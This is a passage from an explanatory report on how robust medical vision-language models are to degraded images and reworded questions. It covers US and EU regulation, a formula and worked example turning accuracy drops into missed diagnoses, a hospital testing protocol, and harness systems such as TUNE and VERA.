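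Three report-drafting products have "breakthrough" designation, which offers closer contact with the FDA and faster review but isn't clearance. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cognita's chest X-ray model had received it by March 2026. Aidoc's First Read followed in June, and Harrison.ai's software in November. Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the software as for investigational use only and says that 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization. These US decisions don't show whether a European body has certified a comparable product.

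The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Most diagnostic software also needs an independent assessment. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and requires their makers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Neither law sets a numerical limit on how far accuracy may fall.

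The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The 2024 text set August 2, 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

### From a benchmark drop to a missed diagnosis

The argument that a benchmark drop means harm to patients has three premises. The perturbation must occur in practice, the model must lose accuracy on the clinical task as well as on the benchmark, and staff and software must fail to catch the errors. For missed diagnoses, one formula combines them:

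extra missed cases = N × p × d × Δ × u

Here N is the number of patients, p is the share who have the disease, and d is the share of those with the disease whose input is perturbed. Δ is the loss in sensitivity (the share of true cases the model detects), and u is the share of extra misses that nobody catches. If any factor is zero, there are no extra missed cases. The benchmarks can estimate only Δ, and most report overall accuracy instead of sensitivity.

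Poor images are common in some settings. Andre, Bresnahan and colleagues (2015) reviewed a week of MRI examinations at one hospital and found significant motion artefacts in 7.5% of outpatient examinations and 29.4% of inpatient and emergency ones (*Toward Quantifying the Prevalence, Severity, and Cost Associated With Patient Motion During Clinical MR Examinations*). Varied wording is even more common, because any system that accepts typed questions will receive the same question in many forms. Missing images and notes from the wrong patient are probably much rarer, but the benchmarks give no rate for either.

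The second premise has mixed support. Some tests used realistic material. MedGemma lost 41% of its accuracy on real, poor-quality but readable retinal photographs, and GPT-5.4 changed its diagnosis for 5.6% to 14.4% of brain tumour patients when researchers reversed the order of the slices. But the 11 to 30 points of recall that LLaVA-Med variants lost on RoMed may be partly due to faulty rewordings, and LLaVA-Med's loss of under 8 points in MedFM-Robust is weak evidence because the model may have barely used the images. Most of the tests also use short questions with fixed answers, while a radiologist's report covers the whole image. None of these studies tracked whether model errors changed patients' care.

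There is good evidence for the third premise, that doctors can follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were staged, and readers may behave differently in a clinic, but the effect is too large to ignore. Doctors also can't depend on the model to flag bad images, since the VLMs in Cheng and colleagues' study flagged fewer than one in five severely distorted ones.

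### A hypothetical example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. These numbers are invented and do not describe any real model. On good images, its sensitivity is 0.80, so it misses 20 cases. On degraded images, sensitivity falls to 0.70. Specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, stays at 0.90, so there are always 90 false alarms. If nobody catches the errors, the result depends on how many of the 100 patients with disease have degraded images:

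| Share with degraded images | Missed cases | Extra missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 21 | 1 |
| 30% | 23 | 3 |
| 100% | 30 | 10 |

If radiologists caught half the extra misses, the figures in the last column would halve. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could overlook the increase in missed cases. If every image were degraded, missed cases would rise by 50%, but accuracy would fall only from 89% to 88%, because 900 of the 1,000 patients are healthy and their results do not change.

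The share of degraded images among all patients can also mislead, because very ill patients may find it harder to keep still or hold their breath. Suppose half of the patients with disease have degraded images, but only a tenth of healthy patients do. Across all patients, 14% of images are degraded, which would suggest 1.4 extra missed cases, but the true number is 5.

In this example, where 10% of images are degraded, eliminating the robustness gap would prevent one missed case, while raising sensitivity on good images from 0.80 to 0.82 would prevent nearly two.

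### Where the usual replies hold

Image quality control helps most when staff can repeat the scan while the patient is still there. Rejecting an image avoids an unreliable answer but may mean another photograph or appointment. A Google screening system in Thailand rejected 21% of 1,838 retinal photographs as too poor to grade (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). Quality control also does not address reworded questions, misleading notes or unusual anatomy in a sharp image.

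Human review works if the reviewer examines the image independently, but that takes time, and saving time is often the reason for buying the software. In a pilot study by Harrison.ai, draft reports cut radiologists' reporting time by 49%. The company also found that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. This is encouraging, but both missed the other 37%. The press release does not include how often radiologists accepted errors in the drafts, which would show whether review works.

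Clinicians' organizations also object to being the main safeguard. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups have told the FDA that technology companies should answer for the safety of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Google's terms, however, pass responsibility to whoever builds on MedGemma. A company that turns a general model into a medical product is therefore the party most likely to have to prove that the product is robust.

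Standard question templates remove variation in wording when a product covers a fixed list of findings, so they suit a tool that checks every chest X-ray for the same conditions better than one that answers free-form questions. But the chosen wording may be one the model answers badly. In McLaughlin and colleagues' pneumonia test, LLaVA-Med v1.5 gave every X-ray the same answer under two of the wordings, so a template using either one would have produced consistent but useless answers. A hospital therefore has to test the exact template it will use.

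Better models make fewer errors, even if their robustness gap stays the same. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores on three public benchmarks of 46.0% for LLaVA-Med v1.5 and 80.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. LLaVA-Med's failures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current product would fail. But higher accuracy does not guarantee that a model relies on the image. In Gurram's tests, frontier models still reported, on average, 45% of the polyps that had been erased from the images.

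### Testing a model on a hospital's own cases

A hospital can measure most of the missing quantities before it uses a model. A reasonable test would have these steps:

1. Choose one task and set the limits in advance. For example, sensitivity for pneumothorax may fall by no more than 5 points on poor but readable X-rays.
2. Collect recent cases from the hospital, with diagnoses from radiologists who have not seen the model's answers. Google recommends data that is not public, because a model may have trained on public test sets.
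3. Pair each clean image with a perturbed one. The archive may hold natural pairs, such as a blurred X-ray and the repeat taken minutes later. For simulated faults, radiologists should confirm that the finding is still visible.
4. Send the same request several times without changes, then in the words that different staff would use. The first step measures random variation, and any additional flips come from the wording.
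5. Remove the image, then substitute one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. If most answers stay the same after the swap, the model is not using the image enough.
6. Include some unreadable images and allow the model to decline. Count how often it declines on these and also on readable ones, since a model that declines everything is no help.
7. Report sensitivity and specificity separately by age, sex, scanner and ward. An average could hide a large loss on portable X-rays from intensive care.

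The number of cases with disease determines how precise the result is. Suppose that among n such cases, the model detects b only on the clean image and c only on the degraded one. The loss in sensitivity and its approximate standard error are:

loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 100 cases, b = 15 and c = 5, the loss is 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. With 400 cases in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points. If 10% of patients have the disease, collecting 100 positive cases takes about 1,000 consecutive patients, so a small hospital may need to pool data with others or select extra positive cases. Measuring the loss within subgroups would require still more cases.

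Shadow deployment is a useful next step. The model runs on live cases, but staff do not see its answers, so the hospital can measure how often poor inputs occur without exposing patients to the model's errors. Testing whether staff would catch those errors requires a separate study in which they see the output.

The hospital should repeat the test after every model update, including minor ones, because a small fix can change how a model performs on images. For example, Google released the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on May 20, 2025, and on July 9 fixed a missing end-of-image marker that had slightly degraded its performance on images. Text-only tasks were unaffected, so a test without images would not have found the fault.

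Updates are harder to control when another company runs the model, since that company may change it without involving the device maker. The FDA's discussion paper raises this problem and suggests repeating the original tests on the modified device. FDA guidance from December 2024 already lets makers get planned changes approved in advance, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services. A hospital can also ask in its contract for a fixed model version and notice of any change.

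### Safeguards built around the model

Ordinary software can prevent some failures by rejecting requests with no image attached and checking that the image and notes belong to the same patient before the model answers. The second check matters because GPT-5's accuracy on chest X-rays fell to 18% when the accompanying text came from a patient in the opposite category. This check would not catch a mistake in the right patient's notes. Software can also ask the model the same question in several wordings and send disagreements to a radiologist, though this misses cases where the answers agree because the model ignores the image.

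More ambitious systems use a harness, which gives the model tools for examining the image and checks its answer. Two papers from November 2026 report large accuracy gains from harnesses, but neither measures how much accuracy the complete system loses on degraded scans or reworded questions.

Huang and colleagues studied tools that mark the region relevant to a question. On chest X-rays, correct marks changed wrong answers to right on 8.1% of the questions but right answers to wrong on another 5.7%, for a net gain of only 2.4 points. Compared with a plain overlay, marking the same region with measuring calipers raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by 14.7 points on chest X-rays and lowered it by 6.0 points on images of polyps. A tool meant to make a model more reliable can therefore also make it sensitive to how the region is marked.

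Their system, TUNE, works in four steps:

1. The model answers from the original image and then decides which structure to mark.
2. A separate tool marks it, in a style that the model has chosen.
3. The model answers again from the marked image.
4. If the two answers differ, the model compares them and decides which to keep.

On average across three test sets, TUNE turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3.7% of all questions, compared with 6.0% when the model simply accepted the answer from the marked image. TUNE's model had also been trained differently, so the comparison step may not explain the whole gap. That step also needed its own training. With only one worked example in the prompt, adding the step lowered accuracy on all four datasets in that test.

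The benefit was smaller for stronger models. GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.7-Flash did better with a lighter version of TUNE than with accepting every tool-based answer. But on the three public benchmarks, they averaged 77.6% and 80.1% with the lighter version, below the 78.7% and 80.2% they averaged without tools.

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Harness Scales General VLMs to Medical Images*, present VERA, which lets a model scroll through a scan, zoom in and take measurements. It also estimates what the model may have overlooked. VERA divides the scan into cells and gives each an expected number of undetected findings, m. After each view, it updates the estimate:

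new m = m × (1 − q × f)

Here f is the share of the cell in view, and q is a weight that rises with the resolution of the view. If m starts at 0.2 and a view with a weight of 0.8 covers half the cell, m falls to 0.12. If the total over all cells is still too high when the model gives its first answer, VERA directs it to areas to view again.

This protects against an incomplete search but not against a misreading, because the estimate falls whenever the model views a cell, even if it misreads the cell. The weight depends on the resolution of the view, so a scan blurred by motion could lower the estimate as much as a sharp one.

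With VERA, GPT-6.1 Sol's sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 10.8% to 69.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 65 nodules, of which the model found 7 without VERA and 45 with it, still missing 20. Part of the gain probably comes from access to the whole scan, since the paper's examples show the unaided model receiving only 16 slices or frames. The paper reports no false-positive rate for this task, so the additional detections may have come with more false positives.

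A harness can also make a model worse. With VERA, Gemma 4-31B scored lower on 6 of 11 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score on heart ultrasound fell from 70.8% to 63.7%. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate VERA in a real clinical setting. A hospital would therefore need to run its local test on the model and harness together. VERA could make human review easier because it saves every view and measurement, so a radiologist could check which ones the model used for its answer.
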